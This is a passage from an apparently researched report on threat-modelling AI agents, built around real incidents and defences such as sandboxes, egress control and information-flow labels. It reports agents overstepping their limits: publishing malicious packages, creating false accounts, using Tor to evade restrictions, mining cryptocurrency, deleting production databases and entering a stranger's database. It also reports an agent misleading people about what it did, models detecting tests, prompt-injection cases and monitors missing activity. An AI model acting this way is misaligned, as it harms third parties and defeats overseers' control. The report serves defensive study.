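| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
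|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked difficult and might behave worse where attacks are easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when they reached the maximum prompt length.

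The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed they were real.

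The rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in Anthropic's simulated exercise, which had no solution within the rules and counted a wider range of harmful actions. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both comparisons, which is stronger evidence than either percentage alone.

### Why the alarms came late

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

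At both organisations, the records already contained evidence of what the agents were doing, but staff searched them only after network monitoring raised an alert. The ROME developers write that their first signal came "not from training curves but from production-grade security telemetry". AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation while it ran. After the alerts, the ROME team matched its records with the times of the firewall alerts, and AISI scanned the transcripts of all its runs for similar behaviour.

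An advantage of network monitoring over reading transcripts is that it doesn't depend on how the model describes its actions. Calling a stranger a persona didn't change where Mythos 5 sent its data. But a network monitor can react only to traffic that looks suspicious. Submitting a pull request means sending data to GitHub, as millions of developers do every day, and AISI had allowed its agents to use the internet. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor, which it did partly to set up its false accounts. An agent that got its code accepted with a single account might not have triggered an alert.

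Cryptocurrency mining is also easy to notice, and security systems have long looked for it because criminals install mining programs on hijacked servers. A firewall would have had more trouble detecting an agent that sent one confidential file to an ordinary website. The two cases therefore probably make general monitoring look more effective than it is. An incident it misses stays unknown unless someone finds it another way, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts.

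An alert also doesn't show who is responsible. The ROME team first suspected an intruder or a configuration fault, and the violations continued while it worked out that its own agent was involved. AISI's staff had a simpler job because the flagged machine belonged to a running test and they could read what the agent on it had been doing.

AISI now requires its staff to justify network access for each evaluation, and Anthropic writes that open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. AISI is also adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and has begun sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Its new monitoring will check actions as they happen and be able to block them, and SC Media reports that a language model will do the checking. That model will have to assess an agent's actions without relying on the agent's claim that its targets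 are simulated. Anthropic's monitor failed to do this with the PyPI package.

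## What a threat model should include

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, what could harm it and how, and what its author does about each threat. The table compares twelve of the cases on the points a threat model for an AI agent has to cover.

| Case | Source of the action | Tool | Authority used | Effect | How it came to light | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
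| Shlegeris's desktop | Overreach | Shell | User's login | Computer no longer booted | User came back | Unclear |
| 48,000 files | Model error | Shell script | User's file rights | Loss of a live project and its history | Agent reported it | Mostly not |
| PocketOS | Overreach and a wrong guess | Web request | Token from an unrelated file | Loss of the production database | Missing data | Yes, from the host's copies |
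| Ash's email reset | Non-owner | Shell | Agent's mail program | Loss of the local email setup | Owner checked the mailbox | Yes, with work |
| Ash's 124 email records | Non-owner | Mailbox and chat | Agent's mailbox | Disclosure of other people's emails | Researchers' test | No |
| Ash's false owner | Impostor | File editing | Agent's right to edit its own files | New instructions, wiped memory | Researchers' test | Not reported |
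| Cursor's review of a pull request | Attacker, through a package | Package manager | User's account | Attacker's control of the machine | Researchers' test | Not reported |
| Nx | Attacker, through a stolen publishing token | Install script | Users' accounts | Exposed secrets of over 1,700 users | Missing signature helped | Passwords yes, disclosure no |
| EchoLeak | Attacker, by email | Document search and browser | Employee's reading rights | Possible leak of confidential data | Researchers' test | No |
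| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Recklessness and an open connection | Shell and internet | New accounts, another company's credentials | Malicious package on 15 systems, entry to a live database | Later search of transcripts | Only in part |
| ROME | Unclear | Sandbox tools | Training servers | Tunnel and cryptocurrency mining | Firewall | Mostly |
| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | Recklessness and loose rules | Shell and internet | New accounts | Malicious code offered to a real project | A student and a network alert | Yes, the maintainer rejected it |

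The table can't show how common each kind of failure is, but a threat model that considered only attackers would miss five of the twelve cases, and perhaps also ROME's, because no outsider was steering the agent. In nine cases, the account already had all the access needed to cause the harm. The first warning never came from a live monitor built to watch agents in any of the twelve.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats involving agents, borrows four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what are people building, how could it fail, how will they respond, and did they do all this well enough? The first question is usually easy to answer for ordinary software, but it is harder for an agent because the answer includes everything the agent's account can reach.

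### What the agent can reach, and whose it is

It makes sense to list what each tool could change, delete, send or publish before considering why a model might use it badly, because only the effects can be listed in full.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent's tools can do things the job doesn't need. Excessive permissions means the tools have more rights on other systems than the job needs. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take high-impact actions without an independent check.

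PocketOS had a problem with permissions, because the token gave access to the whole account, and with autonomy, because Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Ash's email program had too much functionality, since it could reset the whole account, but it also lacked a command for deleting one message. That command would have given Ash a more limited way to do what Shapira wanted. The OWASP entry doesn't cover missing functions like this.

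OWASP's example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The tool its developer chose can also send messages, so a malicious email can make the agent search the inbox and forward what it finds. Removing the sending function would solve this, because the assistant doesn't need it to summarise mail. Nora's agent is harder to fix because it has to send email. It can write to anyone, but it needs to write only to the six teachers.

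The threat model should list each credential separately, because an agent can use it through any tool that reaches the network. It should also record what each credential actually permits. Crane knew what he had created his token for, but he could not have worked out from that what it could delete.

The next part is assets, the things worth protecting. Jin and colleagues name six groups in their threat model for Agentao: local files, credentials, the agent's memory and session state, external services, the integrity of tool results, and the logs that show what happened. The last two are easy to forget, but an agent that can edit its own log can also damage it.

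All six are described from the position of the person running the agent, but in many of the cases somebody else was harmed, such as the people whose emails Ash handed over, the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list, and the user whose account Claude Opus 4.7 deleted. These people had not accepted any risk in return for a useful assistant, and most had no way to learn that an agent was involved. A threat model should therefore record whose data the agent can read, who could receive what it sends, and which strangers use the systems it can change.

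### Where harmful actions come from

The cases support six sources of harmful action:

- attackers who plant instructions in content, as in EchoLeak
- suppliers of software, whether malicious themselves or compromised like Nx
- non-owners who simply ask, as Jannali did
- model error, like the script that followed links into the live project
- model recklessness, as when Mythos 5 published its package
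- misconfiguration by the operator, like Anthropic's open internet connection

One incident can have several causes. Mythos 5 reached PyPI because the connection was open and the model acted recklessly, and removing either cause would probably have prevented the harm.

Published threat models differ mainly in how many of these sources they include. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes only adversaries. It describes three types: people who plant malicious content, people who distribute malicious plugins or tools, and legitimate users of a shared system who try to break out of their own part of it. It treats the agent's core program, the operating system and the model's weights as trusted, and excludes attacks on them.

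Their own findings don't fit this threat model. In one case study, a user made a harmless request for a basic security check, and OpenClaw changed the firewall and improperly restarted services until nobody could reach the system. Each tool call was defensible on its own, and there was no adversary. The researchers report the outage under "Decision Manipulation", although nobody had manipulated the decision. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the model's weights, but that is no reason to trust the model's judgement.

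A threat model that covers only adversaries sets a high standard, because a design that stays safe when an attacker controls everything the language model writes will also survive most of the model's own mistakes. Its weakness is that it treats content, plugins and other users as the only sources of harm, so inspecting those three seems enough. Shlegeris's agent had read nothing malicious and used no plugins, so an inspection would have found nothing.

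Jin and colleagues treat the model as an "unreliable decision-making component". It may be tricked into following an attacker's instructions, misunderstand a policy, generalise too far or choose an unsafe action, even though it has no malicious aims of its own. They also do not rely on instructions in ordinary language as a security boundary. Their approach covers the OpenClaw outage, Shlegeris's desktop and EchoLeak with one assumption and fits these cases better than the adversary-only approach.

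A designer should expect the model to be mistaken about what it is allowed to do and also quite good at finding another route when something blocks it. Mythos 5 met one barrier after another on its way to a PyPI account and kept looking for a way past each of them. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports that opened a protected file through the shell did something similar on a small scale. Calling such a model "unreliable" can mislead, because the word suggests random faults, and a second barrier helps a great deal against those since both rarely fail together. A model that is both mistaken about its permissions and good at getting around obstacles calls for barriers as solid as those against an intruder, even if it means no harm.

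### What OWASP's lists cover

OWASP's guide falls between the two approaches. It describes 17 threats, 15 of them in wording that assumes an attack. The other two are actions that nobody can trace afterwards and "misaligned and deceptive behaviours", in which an agent develops a harmful strategy "without direct malicious input". Mythos 5 fits the second description well. But a longer explanation later in the guide attributes such behaviour either to prompt injection, which is an attack, or to a model's tendency to get around constraints.

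The guide also distinguishes this behaviour from random error, which leaves no obvious place for the 48,000 deleted files, since no attacker was involved and the agent had no strategy. Someone could work through all 17 threats as a checklist without considering a badly written script. The excessive agency entry would cover such a script because it applies whatever the cause.

OWASP published its other list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and that edition was still current in late November 2026. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises the entries. The table pairs each entry with the closest matching case in this report.

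| Entry | Meaning in brief | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's goal | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Agent misuses a legitimate tool | Ash's email reset |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Agent reuses or leaks inherited credentials | PocketOS |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Compromised tools or plugins change the agent's behaviour | Nx, in part |
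| Unexpected code execution | Agent runs unsafe code without isolation or review | Cursor's review |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text influences later behaviour | The "constitution" that Ash saved |
| Insecure communication between agents | Messages allow impersonation or injection | No close match |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Ash sharing its compromised rules |
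| Exploitation of human trust | Somebody abuses a user's trust in the agent | No close match |
| Rogue agents | Compromised or misaligned agent acts harmfully | Mythos 5 |

This list covers accidents more fully than the 17 threats do. According to TechRepublic, an ambiguous request or excess privilege can lead to tool misuse, as can poisoned input, and an agent can abuse credentials unintentionally.

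The last entry, rogue agents, is the least helpful. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses an incident at the coding platform Replit as its example. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. From the outside, this looks a lot like the PocketOS incident. An investigator who classifies such a case as a rogue agent will examine the model, while one who classifies it as privilege abuse will ask what credentials the agent had. Both are worth doing, but the database's owner can change the credentials the same day.

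OWASP also publishes a ranked list of risks for language model applications in general, which it updated in August 2026. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, as saying that excessive agency is "now number three". It was sixth in 2025, which is why the older entry has that number in its title. Bargury adds that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

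They agree much less about prompt injection, which is first on the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by number of incidents alone. OWASP explains that companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, and Zhong and colleagues' 7% calls for similar caution, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few incidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, on another OWASP report from 2026, suggests that prompt injection is a common cause of failures, but that report concerns agents, while the ranking covers all kinds of language model applications.

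None of these rankings can set priorities for a particular agent. If Nora has only one agent, insecure messages between agents aren't a risk, and the risk from its shell doesn't depend on how many other companies have had trouble with their agents' shells.

### Whether accidents are a security matter

Some security engineers would object to including accidents in a threat model. They see security as dealing with opponents who choose the weakest point and adapt when somebody strengthens it. They would leave accidents to reliability engineering, which has its own methods, such as testing, backups and gradual releases. A threat model that covers both could become so long that nobody uses it.

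The objection applies fairly well to the case of the 48,000 files. The agent had permission to delete the old mirror, but the script had a bug. Either a test run on a small copy or an up-to-date backup would have dealt with the problem, and both are ordinary reliability measures.

No attacker was behind the agent that deleted PocketOS's volume, but a thief who found the same token could have sent the same request. Narrower tokens and a delay on deletions would have protected the company against both the agent and a thief. If the security team had left the token to the reliability team because no intruder was involved, it would have ignored a weakness that an intruder could use.

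The Mythos 5 cases can't be divided into accidents and attacks, because what was an accident for one organisation was an attack on another. In July, Anthropic more or less called the PyPI incident an operational failure. But the security company whose database the model entered had an intruder, and it made no difference to that company whether a human was behind it. OWASP also now argues against treating AI safety and AI security as separate disciplines once a system has autonomy and tools, according to *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* in Cyber Security News.

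The objection is still right about probability. Past accidents are some guide to future ones because bugs don't adapt to defences, but past attacks are a poor guide because an attacker who finds one email that works will send it again. A threat model can use one list of effects for both accidents and attacks and still estimate their likelihood separately.

### Paths through several tools

A review that examines tools one at a time will miss many escalation paths. OWASP notes that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways even if every tool enforces its own restrictions. In its example, each tool works as intended, but the agent retrieves sensitive data through one service and then puts it in a reply that a user can see.

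Listing every chain of tool calls is impractical, because an agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, even before counting differences in what each call contains. It is more practical to work backwards from an unacceptable effect, such as the student list leaving the school. The analyst asks which tools could produce that effect as a last step, then what each of those tools would need and which other tools could supply it. Willison's lethal trifecta already describes one such path, for data theft by an attacker.

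The number of paths can grow while the agent works. Each credential it finds may open another system, where it may find more credentials. This is roughly how Mythos 5 got from an exercise to a stranger's database. Other agents count as tools too. Clinton's incident agent had no access to code, but its chat tool connected it to an agent that did. A threat model should therefore follow each path past the first system, at least until the next credential would give access to someone else's property.

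### Effects that outlast the session

Closing the agent's window doesn't undo its changes and may not stop the processes it started, such as the two scripts that Ash left running. The agent can also leave behind things that have no effect until later, such as a scheduled job, a changed setting, an installed package, a folder that all staff can now open, or an account on an outside website.

Changes to the agent's own files are the hardest to notice, because they take effect in later conversations that look normal. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the rule when refusing harmless requests. A user who saw only those refusals would probably have blamed the model.

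Ordinary logs tend not to connect an agent's actions to their later effects. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a job for the operating system to run an hour later. A log of prompts and tool calls shows the agent creating the job, but not what the job did. The job's effects appear in a log of activity on the machine, which attributes them to the system's scheduler because it starts all such jobs. An earlier tool, AgentSight, combined the two kinds of record, but it followed only programs that the agent itself had started and matched events partly by how close together they happened. It therefore could not link the job to the agent after an hour's delay.

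AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes to identify the exchange with the model that led to it. Any program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In one demonstration, the researchers traced a delayed job's network connection to the original request. In another, they traced a command in one session to an instruction file the agent had written in an earlier session. The tool slowed three test tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

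Two demonstrations are not much evidence, and the researchers have not measured how often a label goes missing or attaches to something unrelated. The tool works inside a single machine's operating system, so it could not follow a changed permission on a remote drive. To detect remote changes, somebody has to record the remote system's state before the agent starts and compare it with the state afterwards. The threat model should name each kind of lasting effect, where to look for it and how to remove it.

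### Assumptions that somebody can test

Every threat model takes some things for granted. Jin and colleagues state that they trust the host application, the code that enforces permissions, and the operating system's isolation of files and programs. If the enforcement code fails, every permission that depends on it fails too. This is a real possibility, since Zhong and colleagues found many guardrail failures in the harnesses they studied, although they did not study Agentao.

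Several of the cases began with a false assumption that somebody could have tested beforehand by trying to open a web page from Anthropic's test machine, looking up the rights of Crane's token, or checking the developer's mirror for links to the live project. A threat model is more useful if it lists such a test with each assumption, along with what would happen if the assumption were false. In Anthropic's case, the listed consequence would have been that the model would attack real organisations.

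Other assumptions are true at first but become false, as AISI's assumption about internet access and Anthropic's about its incident agent did when newer models arrived. The author should therefore recheck the assumptions whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or credential, even if they have held for a year.

### Detection, recovery and the power to stop

For each effect, the threat model should state who would notice it and how they would do so without relying on the agent's account. Wendler, for example, checked Ash's mailbox himself. Jin and colleagues' harness records a permission decision for every tool call the model attempts, including calls the harness refuses. Such a record helps only if it is stored where the agent can't change it and somebody reads it before something else raises an alarm. Nobody did so in time with ROME or at AISI.

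The speed of an effect matters as much as its visibility. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the 48,000 files took 103 seconds, so nobody could have noticed either in time to stop it. The unsanctioned activity in the AISI test lasted three days, and someone watching could have ended it on the first day. It helps to write down how long each effect takes and how long someone would take to notice it. If the effect finishes before anyone would notice, nobody can stop it, and the threat model has to rely on prevention or recovery.

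Recovery depends on the kind of effect. Deleted files can be restored if there is a copy that the agent's credentials can't reach, and a changed setting can be reversed if somebody knows what it was before. A leaked email can't be recovered, so the plan should say which passwords to change and whom to warn. PocketOS was lucky that Railway had copies, but a company can't plan on that luck. It also can't assume that a backup works until someone has tried to restore it.

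The last part of a threat model is the name of a person who can stop the agent and a tested way to do so, unlike the abort command that did not work for the early version of Opus 4.6. Stopping the model may leave scheduled jobs and background programs running. People outside the organisation may see a problem without knowing there is an agent to stop, as Demir did when he spotted the malicious code in the AISI test.

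### A threat model for Nora's assistant

Nora's agent can read and send email, run a shell and install packages, all with the rights of her account. She first lists the worst harm each tool and credential could allow.

| Tool or credential | Effect within reach | Who bears it | What lasts | First sign | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Agent follows a stranger's instructions | Anyone named in her files | Notes saved to the agent's memory | Tool calls unrelated to the task | Depends on the next step |
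| Sending email | Student list goes to an outsider | Students and their families | The recipient's copy | Her sent mail | None, beyond warning families |
| Shell | Agent overwrites records or settings | School and students | Scheduled jobs, changed settings | A missing or odd file | A separate backup |
| Package manager | A stranger's code runs as Nora | School, and anyone whose data is on the laptop | The package and whatever it added | Unusual traffic, if anyone looks | Rebuilt laptop, new passwords |
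| Shared drive login | All staff can read private notes | Teachers and students | The new access rights | A teacher notices | Old rights, but people may have read the notes |
| Booking system login | Agent changes or cancels lessons | Students | The changed bookings | Complaints | Corrections by hand |

Most of the harm in the fourth column from the right falls on students and teachers, who never chose to use an agent. Nora would probably have thought of her own laptop first.

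Next she considers who or what could cause these effects. A stranger can email her, and a package author can publish a malicious update. A teacher can ask the agent what the others earn. The model can confuse two files or open a locked folder to finish a chart. Nora herself can turn off approval requests on a busy afternoon and forget to turn them back on. Only the first two are attacks, and the teacher may not know the question is improper.

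She then works backwards from the effect she fears most, a leak of the student list. The list could leave in an email, in a web request from the shell, through the code of an installed package, or through a shared folder that the agent opens to outsiders. Turning off outgoing email would close only one of these routes, and she would lose a function she uses every Friday. Three of the four could also be started without a stranger's email, by a package or a mistake by the model. Protecting the list itself, for instance by keeping it where the agent's account can't read it, would cover all four.

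Her assumptions are weaker than she thought. Her backup is on a drive that stays plugged into the laptop, so a command that deletes her files could delete the backup too. She believes her booking login can change only the timetable, but she has never checked. She also assumes that a message from a teacher's address comes from that teacher, but anyone able to imitate the address could ask for the list.

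The agent often works while Nora is teaching. No one else at the school knows it exists, so nobody can stop it during those hours. Closing the laptop would interrupt the agent, but it wouldn't recall emails already sent, and a scheduled job could start when she opened the laptop again. She needs a colleague who knows how to disconnect the machine and change the passwords for the shared drive and the booking system.

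Finally, Nora wants to know how likely all this is. No one can tell her, since no public record counts the tasks that went well. An invented figure can still show how small risks add up. Suppose each task has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, and she gives the agent 200 tasks, about one for every school day in a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 200 go well is 0.999^200, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one harmful action.

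Failures may well not be independent. The same model with the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes, and one planted line in its memory can affect every later task. If failures cluster while the average rate stays at 0.1%, fewer years will have any failures, but those that do will have more of them. In the extreme case, the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised all year and harming something in all 200 tasks, and otherwise it harms nothing. The expected number of harmful actions is still 0.2, but a test of 50 tasks would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

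The 0.1% chance may not stay constant either. If somebody targeted the school for a month and raised the chance to 1% for 20 of the tasks, the yearly figure would rise from 18% to about 32%. The calculation also gives a misplaced chart the same weight as a leaked student list, since each counts as one harmful action, so it can't replace the table of effects.

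## Limits on tools: what they prevent and what they cost

Nora can limit her agent before it acts, while a command runs, or afterwards, when she may still be able to discard what it did. Almost every limit also blocks some work she wants done.

### Accounts, credentials and narrow tools

One simple limit is a separate account for the agent on Nora's laptop, with access to a single shared folder. The operating system then blocks any program the agent starts from opening the payroll file, whether the agent made a mistake, overreached or followed a stranger's instructions. The agent can still ruin whatever is in the shared folder, and most of the damage in the 290 public reports happened inside the project folder. Before each new kind of job, Nora also has to work out which files it needs and copy them into the folder, which is work she hoped the agent would spare her.

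She can also limit the agent's credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it. The virtual machine gets a token that has reduced rights and lasts for one session. If PocketOS had kept powerful tokens out of its agent's reach, the agent could not have found one in an unrelated file. A short token lifetime alone would have helped much less, because the deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Even a new token for the school's shared drive could have let Nora's agent open the teacher's locked folder.

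A narrow tool limits what the agent can do. Nora could replace full access to her mailbox with a tool that sends messages only to the six teachers. The agent might still attach the wrong file, but a stranger couldn't receive it. Cowork offers folders that the agent can only read, and others that it can write to but not delete from. Folders it can write to presumably still allow overwriting, the most common form of damage in the public reports.

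A shell is much harder to replace, because agents use it for everything their other tools don't cover. A coding agent without one could write a program but not run it to see whether it works. Nora's agent could manage without a shell if somebody built it a charting tool, but it would need another new tool when she asked it to sort invoices.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which abilities to combine. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three:

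- processing input from untrustworthy sources
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside

Meta proposes following the rule until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third item also includes making changes, such as deleting the student list.

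Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three abilities. Nora could split such work into two sessions. In the first, the agent would summarise incoming mail but could not send or change anything. In the second, it would draw the chart with software she had already installed and email it to addresses she had typed in herself. The split works only if nothing carries over. If the agent saves a stranger's text in its memory during the first session, the second starts with untrusted input.

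The rule defends against attackers, but it still lets an agent both reach sensitive systems and change them. That combination led to several of the accidents, including the damage to Shlegeris's desktop and the deletion of PocketOS's database. No outsider's text had misled the agents in those two cases, so a company could follow the rule exactly and still lose its database this way.

### How carefully people approve

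Approval prompts could in principle stop any unintended action, because a person judges each request. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless.

A study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Nora would. But even if people were four times as likely to refuse on their own machines, nearly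 half would still approve.

Auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code, caught 89% of the dangerous commands and, as Willison points out, let 11% through. Anthropic also makes the checker, and the study used plainly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Overreach tends to happen in unclear cases like these. The evaluation found that auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because it did not check file edits.

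Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention. But the user has to be watching and able to tell when the work is going wrong, and Nora is usually teaching while her agent runs.

### Checking commands before they run

A program can check every command without getting tired. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rewrites each shell command in a standard form, then scores its structure, the kind of operation, the files involved and any match with known dangerous patterns. Writing to a system file, for example, scores higher than reading it. The checker adds up the weighted scores, allows commands with a low total and blocks those with a high one. If the total falls in between, it blocks the command when one piece of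 evidence is strong enough and otherwise uses a language model to decide.

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. CARE blocked 75.9% of the dangerous ones and 0.9% of the safe ones, taking about two milliseconds per command on average. Liu and colleagues then suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 of the 100 dangerous ones. It would also block about 90 harmless commands, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If only 0.1% of commands were dangerous, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

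CARE barely reduces a model's usefulness. On 300 ordinary shell tasks, a model solved 57.0% with the checker and 57.3% without it. CARE was less effective against 600 attack commands that a language model wrote and the researchers ran in isolated containers. About 75% of these succeeded with no checker, 37% when CARE used only its fixed rules, and 52.5% when it could also use a language model. That model allowed some commands that the rules had flagged. The researchers suspect it did so because it had also written the attacks.

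CARE checks each command without access to the user's request or the earlier commands. It therefore can't detect when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, and it can't check whether Nora wanted a file deleted. This makes it useful against obvious mistakes and crude attacks, but much less useful against overreach, where each command can look like ordinary maintenance. The defence in the LivePI tests did take earlier activity into account.

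### Sandboxes and egress control

Unlike a command checker, a sandbox works the same way however a command is worded. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs can read files and can write inside the project folder, but have no network access unless the user grants it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox already contained. A sandbox like this would stop an agent from replacing an operating system's kernel, but not from deleting the project it is working on.

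Egress control can work even when the user has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. One step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a check for actions the user hadn't requested would not have flagged them. Anthropic concludes that the only defence in such a case is to limit which files and destinations the agent can reach.

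A list of approved destinations can still be too broad. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that address to an attacker's Anthropic account. The company now allows only requests that carry the session's own token. It advises treating each approved destination as permission to use every function it offers.

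Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also block a company's own oversight. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. They can retrieve logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring.

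### Flowsh and information-flow control

A fixed list of destinations allows or blocks a website regardless of what the agent has read. A request to a charting website is harmless if the agent has read only public pages, but may leak data if it has also read the student list. Information-flow control accounts for what the agent has read by labelling data and passing the labels on to everything derived from it.

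Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, apply this to the shell. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and keeps a label for everything the shell has read so far. One part of the label records whether all of the data came from trusted sources, and a single untrusted source makes the whole label untrusted. The other part records who may read the data. If Nora and the teachers may read one file, and Nora and the accountant may read another, then only Nora may read something derived from both:

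{Nora, teachers} ∩ {Nora, accountant} = {Nora}

Suppose Nora's agent downloads a guide from a charting website and also reads the student list, which only Nora may see. The rule the researchers tested lets the shell contact a destination if everything the shell has read is trusted, or if that destination is allowed to read the data.

| What the shell has read | Label | Destinations it may contact |
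|---|---|---|
| Only Nora's instructions | Trusted, public | Any |
| The student list | Trusted, private | Any |
| The charting guide | Untrusted, public | Any |
| The guide and the list | Untrusted, private | Only those allowed to read the list |

In the last case, Flowsh blocks a request to the charting website before it leaves the laptop, and the agent can ask Nora to approve another attempt. The block applies regardless of whether the agent understood the danger or how it worded the command. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a stranger's text that the agent saved on Monday still counts as untrusted on Tuesday. This addresses the Rule of Two's problem with material that carries over between sessions.

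The second row leaves a gap, because an agent that has read only trusted data can still send the student list to the wrong website by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that users can close this gap by removing the exception for trusted data, but they may then have to approve more harmless requests.

The labels also have to be right. In the researchers' coding tests, package registries counted as trusted sources, so a malicious package like the compromised versions of Nx would not have made the shell's label untrusted.

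### What Flowsh costs in completed work

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with sandboxes of different strictness. They used 17 office tasks, such as planning a week or comparing a private project with published research, and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of difficult shell tasks. They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the malicious text.

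| Limit | Office tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed office task | Office tasks completed, no approvals | Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox (allows everything) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
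| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless for shell work, because the agent could not write files and could reach only package registries. Flowsh also stopped every attack, and the agent completed far more tasks than in the strict sandbox. With approvals, the agent completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and needed about 23 times fewer approvals per completed task than with the lax sandbox. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than with the lax sandbox.

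The results with approvals assume an ideal approver, who refuses everything that an attack has influenced and accepts everything else. People can fall far short of that ideal, as the 13.6% in Anthropic's study shows. Flowsh should make the approver's decision easier, because in 39 of 45 attacks its first approval request concerned the attack itself, so the user hadn't already clicked through harmless requests. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this would help real users decide better.

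Without approvals, Flowsh completed all the office tasks that involved only trusted data or only public data. When a task needed both untrusted and private data, it completed 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 of 27 with them. Many of the jobs people want from a personal assistant need both, such as using a private calendar to answer an outsider's email.

### Rules about what influenced an action

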